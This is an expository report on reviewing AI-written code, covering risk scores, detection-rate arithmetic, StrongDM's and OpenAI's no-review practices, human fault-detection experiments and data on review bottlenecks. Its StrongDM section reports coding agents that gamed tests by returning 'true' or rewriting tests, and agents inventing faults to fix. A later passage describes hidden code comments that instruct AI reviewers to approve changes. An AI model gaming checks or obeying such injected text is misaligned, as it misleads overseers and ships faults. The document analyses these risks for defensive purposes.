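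### Closer attention to the riskiest changes

Clearing routine changes prevents harm only if reviewers use the time they save on the dangerous ones. Adams and colleagues did not measure whether Meta's reviewers did so. Paraspatki and colleagues tested a related question in a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Over five weeks, they randomly assigned an extra reviewer to about half of the 15,794 changes that Meta's score placed in the riskiest 5%. Authors in that group also saw a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk, but they could override it by giving a reason.

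The extra reviewer and the warning led to 6% more comments and 5% more revised versions. Authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing to merging grew by only 0.45%.

The researchers describe these as proxies for review quality, and none of them counts faults caught. An author can lower a risk score by removing a fault or by rewriting the code so that it looks less like code that caused trouble before. Reviewers' active reading time rose by less than 1%, which suggests they did not examine the changes much more closely. The trial shows that a flag and an extra reviewer change what people do and add little delay, but it does not show how many incidents this prevents.

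### How many harmful changes get through

Suppose a team proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful. A risk score flags 10% of all changes for human review, including 60% of the harmful ones. Adams and colleagues use those two percentages as an illustration, not a measured result. Suppose also that reviewers find the fault in half of the harmful changes they read.

Reviewers then read 100 changes, 12 of them harmful, and catch 6. The other 14 escape: people read 6 of those and missed the fault, and nobody ever saw the remaining 8. In general:

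caught = B × r × d

Here B is the number of harmful changes, r is the share of them that the score flags, and d is the share of those flagged changes that reviewers catch. In the example, reviewers catch 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 harmful changes. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 12, because they would never see the other 8.

Suppose the team instead reads all 1,000 changes in the same total time. Each change gets a tenth as much attention, so the detection rate will probably fall. Reading everything still catches more harmful changes if it finds over 30% of them, because 30% of the 20 is 6, the number caught by reading only the risky changes. In general, the break-even detection rate is r × d.

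The next table repeats the calculation with the best model in Abreu and colleagues' tests, still assuming that careful reviewers find half of what they see.

| Changes people read, out of 1,000 | Harmful changes flagged | Harmful changes caught, out of 20 | Hurried reading of everything does better if it finds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 2.6 | 13% |
| 100 | 42% | 4.2 | 21% |
| 500 | 89% | 8.9 | 44% |

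If that model flags 10% of changes, hurried reading of everything can match careful reading of the flagged changes by finding a smaller share of the faults than in Adams and colleagues' illustration. If it flags half, hurried reading must find a much larger share, but reviewers must then read five times as many flagged changes and may no longer find half the faults.

The true r may also be lower than these tests suggest. The model learned from changes that caused incidents after passing Meta's ordinary process, which includes human review. When a reviewer caught a fault, the corrected change caused no incident, so it gave the model no evidence that this kind of fault is dangerous. If people stop reading low-scoring changes, faults they used to catch may get through, and the model will have had little training in recognising them.

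Automated checks can recover some of the harmful changes that the score misses. If a is the share of harmful unflagged changes that these checks stop, the formula becomes:

caught = B × (r × d + (1 − r) × a)

If an AI reviewer stops half of the 8 harmful changes that no person reads, the total caught rises from 6 to 10. The calculation should count only faults that earlier tests missed, since B already excludes the rest.

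A team that reads everything can run the same AI reviewer, so this improvement isn't unique to review by exception. Suppose both teams run it on every change and it stops half of what the people miss. Review by exception then catches 6 through people and 7 through the AI reviewer, for a total of 13. A team whose hurried reading finds 30% also catches 13 in total. The break-even point is still 30%, provided the AI reviewer is equally good at catching what each team missed.

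### Auditing the changes nobody read

A team that reads only flagged changes can't tell how many harmful ones it is missing. It can estimate the number by having people closely examine a random sample of the unflagged changes. Auditors who instead choose changes that look interesting learn little about the rest.

Even if auditors find no faults in a sample of unflagged changes, some of the rest may be harmful. If a share p of the unflagged changes is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all harmless is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if auditors find nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen changes, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged changes are harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires a clean sample of about 3,000. Even then, a system that merges 10,000 unread changes a day could be merging up to ten harmful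 ones among them.

In the example, 8 of the 900 unflagged changes are harmful. An audit of 100 unflagged changes would include none of the 8 about 39% of the time, in which case the team might wrongly conclude that its score had flagged every harmful change.

The same reasoning applies to RADAR's 60-day record. If a runbook has merged 100 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 3%. The record becomes persuasive only after thousands of changes, and only if Meta notices the incidents and traces them to the right change. The daily caps limit the damage a runbook can do while its record is still short.

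A team should also audit each major source of changes separately, because the combined result can be good even when one runbook among many safe ones is bad. An old result is weak evidence about a runbook whose instructions or underlying model have since changed.

These limits assume that auditors find every fault in the changes they examine. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, so a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above about 2%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted errors. The same test would estimate what share of faults auditors find, though the estimate will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones.

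## The case for ending human code review

Review by exception keeps people reading the riskiest code, but some researchers and companies would let most changes merge without anyone reading them. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review, that people who approve agents' code provide little assurance, and that human review is not worthwhile for routine changes. At least one company has gone further than the paper and told its engineers not to review code at all.

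### Whether agents can do everything review does

Monperrus lists four purposes of review: finding faults, enforcing style and standards, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. The argument about faults is that a person reads the edited lines, while an agent can also read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved. An agent can then write and test a fix, whereas a person would leave a comment and wait.

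The main evidence is agents' rising scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. An early attempt with GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the issues. Monperrus puts the best agents of 2026 above 80%.

That is strong evidence that agents can fix code, but judging a change is a different task. On SWE-bench, the agent is given a known issue, and its fix is checked with tests. A reviewer has to work out whether anything is wrong, often without a test that would settle it. If an agent fixes 80 of 100 issues, an agent replacing the reviewer would have to pick out the 20 failures, and SWE-bench doesn't measure whether it can. Monperrus also cites research in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained reviewers, but the quality of comments doesn't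 measure what share of the faults a reviewer found.

Agents would automatically correct style problems, such as inconsistent names and unidiomatic code. This leaves out structural problems, which are a large part of what reviewers find. Monperrus replies that teams should settle larger design questions in design documents and separate architecture reviews. But in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% said that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change, and 20% disagreed. For those 44%, review may be the only time anyone on their team discusses the design.

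Agents would pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation whenever a change merges. Human review may already be getting worse at passing on knowledge. Half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said it had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. However, a developer can ignore an agent's explanation more easily than a change waiting for their approval. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it, but gives no separate argument for team awareness.

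### Approval that only looks like assurance

Most companies first responded to coding agents by having the agent write the code and a person approve it. Monperrus calls this a dead end for two reasons. First, an agent can produce hundreds of lines that read well but contain a subtle mistake, which a person is unlikely to spot by reading. The person approves the change because it looks right and the tests pass, so the company wrongly believes that someone has really checked the code. Second, review becomes a bottleneck, and people hurry as the queue grows.

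The point about volume is hard to dispute for any team that lets its agents produce as much code as they can. The point about assurance depends on how people behave. Monperrus supports it by citing *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a conference talk about Microsoft. The talk came years before coding agents, and the summary doesn't mention rubber-stamping. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described rubber-stamping, so Monperrus may still be right.

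Monperrus also cites the talk as evidence that people miss deep logical faults. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. They didn't sort the defects by depth or count the ones that reviewers missed. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the 15% figure doesn't measure the detection rate. If 15 of 100 comments identify faults, reviewers could have found 15 of 16 faults or 15 of 150.

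Czerwonka and colleagues wanted companies to use code review more precisely, but didn't propose ending it. They asked whether every change should get the same treatment. Developers found only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. The share of useful comments also fell noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files. These results favour small changes and reviewers who know the code. *CodeFlow*, a later discussion by Czerwonka, Greiler and colleagues, added that comments identifying functional problems were among those developers valued most.

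### What a human review costs

Monperrus's economic argument is that as agents find more faults, each one that only a person would catch costs more to find. Fewer of those faults are left, but an hour of a reviewer's time costs as much as before. For example, suppose a review takes half an hour, an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, and in one change out of 200, reviewers catch a fault that every automated check missed. Each catch then costs $10,000, which is cheap for a fault that would have charged every customer twice but expensive for a misaligned button. If better agents halve the number of faults left for people to find, the cost per catch doubles to $20,000.

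Monperrus says review of routine changes is already no longer worthwhile, but doesn't report how often people catch what agents miss, or what the agents cost to run. The estimate of how much time developers spend on review is also uncertain. Monperrus puts it at 10 to 15% of working hours at large organisations, citing the study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues, but that study's average of 3.2 hours a week is 8% of a 40-hour week. Czerwonka and colleagues cited a survey that put the average at six hours a week, but Microsoft's review tool later recorded only about 20 minutes of active use a day. The tool would have missed any time reviewers spent thinking or reading code elsewhere.

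Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. People would also step in when an agent reported low confidence. Agents would check every change and produce test coverage figures, security scans, style reports and a record of their reasoning. This is review by exception, but it exempts far more code from human review than Meta does. Ordinary features, bug fixes, dependency updates and restructuring would normally merge on an agent's approval.

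The paper's conclusion adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. This group could be large, and agents would struggle to tell which changes belong to it. An agent reviewing the subscription fix can't report that it lacks the company's promise to customers in Auckland if it doesn't know the promise exists.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets two rules for the team: people must not write the code, and the code "must not be reviewed by humans".

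The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents learned to cheat. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team therefore began to use what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase, where the agent writing the code can't see it. Development then works roughly as follows:

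1. A person provides a starting point, which may be a detailed specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
2. Agents write the code.
3. Other agents act as users and run the scenarios against the finished program.
4. A language model judges what happened. The team calls the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user "satisfaction".
5. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the program. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

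In the subscription example, a scenario might have a simulated customer in Auckland try to log in just before and just after the subscription ends in local time. That would catch the time zone fault without anyone reading the code, but only if someone had thought to test a customer in Auckland.

StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack and the login provider Okta, which limit how often a program can contact them. The team had agents build working imitations of six such services, which it calls digital twins. With the twins, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the internal numbers of a machine learning model, which engineers judge by the model's behavior instead of trying to read them.

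The comparison with machine learning also points to a weakness. Researchers hold back some data when they train a model so that they can later test it on examples that weren't used to develop it. If StrongDM's agents keep revising a program until it passes the hidden scenarios, those scenarios are being used to develop it, even if the agents never read them.

People still decide what the software should do, write and maintain the scenarios, and investigate failures. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a member of the team recommends that risky work wait for a person's approval and that agents be allowed to make no change. An agent that has to make a change may invent a fault to fix. For a real fault, the agent should supply a recording of the failure, the edits, proof that the failure no longer occurs, and a note of anything still uncertain. A person can then judge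 the evidence without studying every line of code.

The same essay lists ways the system can fail. The scenarios may check the wrong thing, agents may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and a digital twin may stop matching the real service. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults the system has missed, so outsiders can't tell how often these failures happen.

*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. Willison compared the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective, and was struck that StrongDM was building security software this way. Willison worried more about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI use for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would also pay for ten hours of human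 review a day, although StrongDM's spending covers writing the code as well as checking it.

### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, used the company's coding agent, Codex, to produce about a million lines of code and merge roughly 1,500 changes. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product.

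An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments, and repeats the process until they all approve the change. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it, read its logs, and record videos of the application before and after fixing a fault. Human review before merging is optional.

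The engineers put much of their effort into the "harness", their term for the tools, documents and automatic rules around the agents. Custom checks control which parts of the program may depend on which others, and their error messages include instructions for Codex to fix violations. When an engineer notices a recurring problem, the team adds a rule or document so that agents avoid it. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning them up. Agents now look for such patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

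The team lets changes merge with few obstacles because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This practice is reasonable for an internal test product, where a fault may briefly inconvenience colleagues. It is harder to defend for software like StrongDM's, where a fault could give the wrong person access to a company's systems.

People also check the product after changes merge. In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said engineers read a sample of merged code to see where the agents were struggling. A person starts each release and must approve a short test of the application before it goes out. Lopopolo also stressed that the team had started with an empty codebase and that its methods might not work everywhere. The team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

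### When the AI reviewer approves a fault

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may approve faulty code without any sign of doubt. One proposed remedy is to merge a change only if several agents, reviewing it independently, all approve. Another is to train AI reviewers to say when they don't know, and to check that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Extra reviewers help less if they miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of faults will get past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 10% still will. Monperrus recognises this danger when similar models write and review the code, and recommends models that specialise in security for the final security check. That could help with known kinds of security fault, but it wouldn't help much if every model misread what the customer wanted.

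An AI reviewer's approval also depends on its instructions. Lopopolo told Latent Space that Codex at first acted on every review comment, so some changes never settled. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging, and it let the authoring agent reject or postpone their comments. This kept work moving, but it makes "all agent reviewers are satisfied" a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

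Attackers can exploit this dependence on instructions by hiding a message in a code comment that tells the AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus says that researchers have no complete defence against this attack, and that human reviewers don't pose this risk.

### How common AI self-review is

Few teams have gone as far as StrongDM, but many already let agents check their own work. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe and found that 47% worked at organisations that rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). The finding suits the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, and 377 people can't represent the whole industry.

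Most of this self-review seems to supplement human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. That review is often partial, as 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mainly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organisations tracked faults that reached production, so many of the others would struggle to tell whether dropping human review had done any harm.

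Some teams are ending review without deciding to. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, in which changes merged without review rose 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Unlike StrongDM, these teams may not have built anything to replace the reviewer.

Responsibility is also unsettled. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48% of respondents, and the person who approved it by 14%. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't ready for software built this way.

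### Where the three views part

People can disagree about who should answer for code whatever the evidence shows. Most of the dispute, though, comes down to five questions of fact:

- How many faults do people catch that automated checks miss? The fewer they catch, the harder it is to justify the cost of reading every change.
- Do reviewers stay alert when a machine wrote the code and most of it is fine? If not, human approval gives little assurance, even for the riskiest changes.
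- Do risk scores, summaries and AI comments direct people to the right places? Review by exception depends on this more than the other views do.
- Can tests and scenarios replace reading? StrongDM's method fails wherever a serious fault doesn't show up in the behaviour that its scenarios examine.
- Do AI reviewers miss different faults from the ones AI authors make? If they miss the same ones, adding more agents won't make up for removing the person.

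## How many faults reviewers find, and what haste does to that

In most experiments, one person reviewing code alone finds between one-sixth and one-half of the faults in it. Some reviewers find none, and some faults are missed by nearly everyone. Slower readers tend to find more. This is a problem for reviewers of AI-written code, because an agent can quickly produce a change that would take more than a working day to read carefully.

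### Counting the faults that reviewers miss

Researchers usually measure detection rates by planting a few faults in a working program and giving it to people who don't know what is wrong with it. Some researchers write the faults by hand. Others use mutation operators, which are rules for small mechanical edits, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". That edit would produce the fault in the subscription example.

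*A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* used mutation operators to plant three faults in each of three short Java programs. In a pilot, three people reviewed a program for sorting and searching. They made four of nine possible detections (three faults for each of three people) in about 12 minutes, and also reported five faults that did not exist.

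Researchers score such experiments by reading every comment and counting a fault as found only if a comment makes the author aware of it. A comment on the right line may not do so, because it may be about a variable's name.

Comment counts and incident counts can't replace this. Comment counts leave out the faults reviewers missed. Incident counts depend partly on how well the company tests its code, so they can fall while reviewers get worse.

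Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and participants in these experiments review unfamiliar code without being able to question its author. The experiments are therefore better for comparing how many faults different groups find than for predicting what a particular team will find at work.

### What share people find

The highest figures come from older research on formal inspections, which *A Survey of Quality Assurance Practices in Biomedical Open Source Software Projects* summarises. Industrial code reviews found 57% of faults on average, and the best found 70%. Individuals did much worse. The typical reviewer found about 25% of faults in one set of experiments and 31% in another, and in a third the average person found 5.5 of 33, or 17%. Participants in one experiment found 52%, but they had a checklist, class diagrams and written specifications, and they reviewed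 only 200 lines of Java that they already knew.

Experiments on modern review vary even more. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems when they worked without AI comments, though most of those problems concerned maintainability.

At the other extreme, 67 professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India found about 8% of the faults in three changes. For each change, at least half of its reviewers found nothing. Many of the developers had never reviewed code before, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. These are poor conditions for reviewing, but many real reviews also happen at the end of a long day.

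The developers spent an average of 16 minutes on the smallest change, which had 31 lines, and found 12.5% of its faults. They spent only about 20 minutes on each of the other two, and found 7.5% of the faults in the 490-line change and 2.4% in the 233-line one. The 233-line change had more branches to follow, so the number of lines is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to review.

### Faults that reviewers weren't looking for

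Security faults show how much the detection rate depends on the type of fault. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Every version contained an ordinary fault in a corner case. Some versions also allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The others failed to check a quantity that the user supplied. Both security faults come from trusting unchecked input, and the same kind of fix works for both. Reviewers who missed the security fault were then told that there was one and could look again.

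In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. It could also write a user's unencrypted password to an error log. One group got no special instructions, and another was told at the start to look for security problems.

| Planted fault | Reviewers who found it without a hint | Reviewers who found it with a hint |
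|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corner case | 52% | 52% (nobody found it on the second look) |
| SQL injection | 65% | 81%, counting both looks |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | 32%, counting both looks |
| Outdated password algorithm | 21% | 61% |
| Password written to a log | 3% | 46% |

Only one of the 33 people without instructions noticed the logged password. That person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about logging card numbers. The others most often said they missed it because they were focusing on something other than security.

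In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to focus on security raised the share of faults they found from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times, when the two faults and all the groups given that instruction are taken together. That is a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a fault, but that figure compares odds. These rates may overstate how well reviewers in general do, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it, and those who did were probably keener than most.

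Review by exception could use this result by telling reviewers why a change was flagged. A risk score without a reason directs a reviewer to the right change, but they may still read it for structure and naming and miss a password in the log. A reviewer who knows the concern is security is much more likely to find it.

A hint can also narrow what people look for. Participants in the 2021 experiment heard that the code contained a security problem just before they took their second look. None of them found the ordinary fault on that look, and they may have stopped looking for anything but the security problem.

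### How fast people can read

The best-known evidence on reading speed is *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009). The study analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from developers following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people review their own work and record their time and mistakes. Reading speed affected how many faults developers removed, even after the researchers controlled for other factors. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the faults in their code.

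This is good evidence that speed matters, but the developers were reviewing their own programs. They knew what each line was meant to do. A colleague has to work that out, but may notice a wrong assumption that the author would repeat during review. Someone else reading at the same pace may therefore find a different share of the faults. The finding also doesn't show that review suddenly stops working above 200 lines an hour.

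In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code review software, published a study of reviews at Cisco that recommends similar limits, advising people to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer faults per thousand lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases.

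SmartBear measured faults found per line, not the share of faults present that reviewers found. Suppose a developer renames a function in 800 places. A reviewer can read that change very quickly and will find few faults per line because there are few to find. The Cisco data can't distinguish this case from one in which a hurried reviewer overlooks dozens of faults. The study also comes from a company that benefits when people take code review seriously. Its result agrees with Kemerer and Paulk's, but would be weak evidence by itself.

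At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours to read. Fagan limited inspection sessions to two hours, so one careful reader would need five sessions. Google's developers spent 3.2 hours a week on review in 2016, so the change would take one of them more than three weeks. A reviewer who finishes it in an hour reads at ten times the pace in Kemerer and Paulk's result. The developers in India read their 490-line change at a similar speed, about 1,500 lines an hour.

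The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI's team made human review optional. Reading a million lines at 200 an hour takes 5,000 hours, which is most of the time seven engineers could work during the five-month project. When people wrote the code and changes were small, reviewers had time to read carefully. Google's median change of 24 lines, for example, would take about seven minutes at the same rate.

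### Working against the clock

Reviewers may read quickly because the code is easy or because a deadline is close. To isolate the effect of a deadline, an experiment has to give people the same task with and without time pressure. Most of the controlled evidence on time pressure comes from tasks related to code review, such as reviewing requirements and testing software by hand.

In an experiment at Aalto University in Finland, 54 software engineering students designed tests for a cash machine or an online shop and looked for faults in its written requirements. Most did the exercise twice, once with time pressure and once without. The pressure came from scoring that rewarded speed. A student's points would be multiplied by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, left unchanged at 45 minutes, and cut to a fifth at 85 minutes.

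Students under pressure found an average of 4.3 faults in the requirements, compared with 4.8 for students without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Students under pressure also found more faults an hour, 5.9 compared with 4.3 for the others, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that pressure reduced detection only by leaving students less time, not by making them worse at finding faults.

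More experienced students may even have benefited from time pressure. Those with more work experience found 4.8 faults under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the less experienced found 4.1 and 5.1. This pattern was also too weak to rule out chance, but Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* and found other evidence that knowledge changes how people respond to pressure. Most of the high-quality studies they reviewed reported that people under time pressure produced more but did worse work. In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), described in *More testers*, people who tested software by hand with less time also found fewer faults but found them faster.

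When reviewers find the obvious faults first, a hurried review can find more faults per hour but a smaller share of the total. Suppose a change contains ten faults. A careful reviewer finds six in two hours, or three an hour. A hurried reviewer finds three in half an hour, or six an hour. A manager who tracks faults per hour would prefer the hurried reviewer, who misses seven faults instead of four.

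Whether quick or careful review does more good depends on what happens to the rest of the queue. Suppose a team has two hours and four changes to review, each with 10 faults. Reading all four quickly catches 12 of the 40 faults, and 28 escape. Reading one carefully catches 6, and if the other three merge unread, 34 escape. If the other three wait until somebody has time to read them carefully, the team eventually catches 24. Haste therefore does the most damage when the team could have waited. If the alternative is no review at all, a quick look may be worth having, unless the team can tell which change is dangerous and read that one carefully.

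This reasoning assumes that hurried people look for the same things as careful ones, only for less time, which may not be true. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), a family of experiments on software testers, found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias. Testers with this bias check that a program does what it should and neglect to try things that might break it. If reviewers react the same way, a hurried one might confirm that the subscription fix lets customers in on the last day but never consider time zones. The Aalto experiment showed no sign of this, but its students were reviewing written requirements, and a small experiment could have missed the effect.

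Records of real reviews also suggest that time helps. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, and compared 516 in which developers caught a security fault with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the fault when the review took longer, and less likely when the change touched more directories or when they had done more reviews, which the study links to fatigue. These are correlations, and a review can take longer because it sat in a queue or because someone had already spotted a problem and started a discussion.

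No good experiment has tested how a deadline affects people's ability to find faults in AI-written code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They gave 32 practitioners up to ten minutes for each of four Python files of about 77 lines, and told them that an AI system had written parts of the code. A participant who used all ten minutes would read about 460 lines an hour, more than twice Kemerer and Paulk's pace. But everyone had the same time limit, people had actually written all the code, and the study did not score which faults participants found. Any estimate of how haste affects the review of agents' work is therefore an extrapolation from other tasks and from code that people wrote.

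### What helps a hurried reviewer

Teams that can't give reviewers more time usually try smaller changes first. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports experimental evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well. It also reports that people with more working memory are better at finding faults spread over several parts of the code. A smaller change should leave reviewers less to remember.

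Splitting a change doesn't clearly help reviewers find more faults, however. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, 28 developers reviewed either a change that mixed several purposes or the same work split into separate changes. Those who reviewed the split version reported fewer false problems, but both groups found about the same number of real faults. The changes were of average size, so the result may not hold for 2,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, 2,000 lines take ten hours to read whether or not they are split, and splitting them may make it harder to see a fault in how two of the changes work together.

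Checklists have a mixed record. Braz and colleagues told two further groups to look for security problems and also gave them a checklist, which had 22 items for one group and only the seven relevant to the change for the other. The share who found the logged password stayed at 46% in both groups. The share who noticed the outdated algorithm was 57% with the long list and 68% with the short one, against 61% with the instruction alone. Both lists contained items that pointed to the planted faults, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

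The experiment in India tested an ordinary checklist and a guided one, which took people through the code one class and method at a time. Developers found 7.0% of the faults without a checklist, 9.7% with the ordinary one and 7.3% with the guided one, differences too small to conclude anything from. There were hints of a benefit on individual changes, such as the 31-line one, where the guided group found 20% of the faults and the group without a checklist found 7%. But the guided group also averaged 82 minutes on the three reviews, against 51 for the group without a checklist, so part of any benefit may have come from slowing people down. This makes a guided checklist a poor choice for reviewers who are short of time.

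Reading the tests before the code they check is a simpler strategy. The 2021 literature review describes a controlled experiment in which people who did this found more faults in the tests and the same proportion in the code. This small gain may be useful when an agent wrote both the tests and the code.

A second reviewer adds more, at least in theory. If each person has a chance p of finding any given fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n people finds it is:

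1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 25% chance of finding any given fault, two reviewers find 44% of the faults on average and three find 58%, close to the industrial average of 57%. If each has a 50% chance, two find 75%.

These figures are too optimistic if some faults are much harder to find than others, as the experiments on security suggest. Suppose half the faults are easy, so that each reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 10%. One person then finds 50% overall. Two people find 99% of the easy faults and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall, compared with 75% if all faults were equally hard to find. The second reviewer mostly finds faults the first has already found, and the 2,000-line change now takes 20 hours of reading.

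Giving the second reviewer a different job should help more than having both do the same one. By the formula, two of Braz and colleagues' uninstructed reviewers would have had about a 6% chance of noticing the logged password, while one who knew to look for security problems had a 46% chance.

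## How review has coped with the growing volume of AI-written code

When agents produce more changes than a team can read carefully, the extra changes may wait longer for review, get a quicker review or merge unread. Company records up to 2026 show all three. On average across hundreds of firms, changes waited longer and drew more comments. At one company with an output target, far more changes merged without any human review.

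### More code, longer waits

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured what happened when companies adopted coding agents. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data covered GitHub activity, calendars, and tasks in Jira, where teams record work and mark it finished. Companies adopted agents at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopting company with the trend at companies that had not yet adopted. The comparison is sound if the early adopters would have followed the same trend as the rest had they not adopted agents.

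The paper's results have changed as the data has grown. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reflects October press coverage based on an August version. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
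| Data runs to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

The October headline now looks too strong. The August version ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that. The estimate may be higher because agents became more useful in the five added months, or because the set of firms was different. Either way, finished work grew much less than the number of changes. Bigger tasks don't seem to explain the gap, because the August version used a model to predict how long each task should take and found no increase in the average.

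Both versions point to review as the bottleneck. The August version reported longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes needing revisions. The November version reported that the time from submitting a change to approval was up 56.1% and comments per change were up 38.6%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each took nearly 60% longer.

Firms also moved people's time towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on coding fell 22.7% and the labour spent on review rose 43.4%. Review labour grew about as fast as the code did, so firms don't seem to have given up on scrutiny. The 38.6% rise in comments is weaker evidence of careful reading, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. People still wrote most of the comments, but AI tools could have written the whole increase, which makes up only 28% of the new total.

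Woodruff argues that the gap between changes and finished work comes from reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which fits that explanation. But some of the missing output may still be waiting in the queue, and some tasks may now take several changes instead of one. Bug reports also leave out faults that nobody has reported yet.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar gap between code written and software released. According to IT Brew, agents that work alongside a developer in real time raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Across four app marketplaces, the study found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

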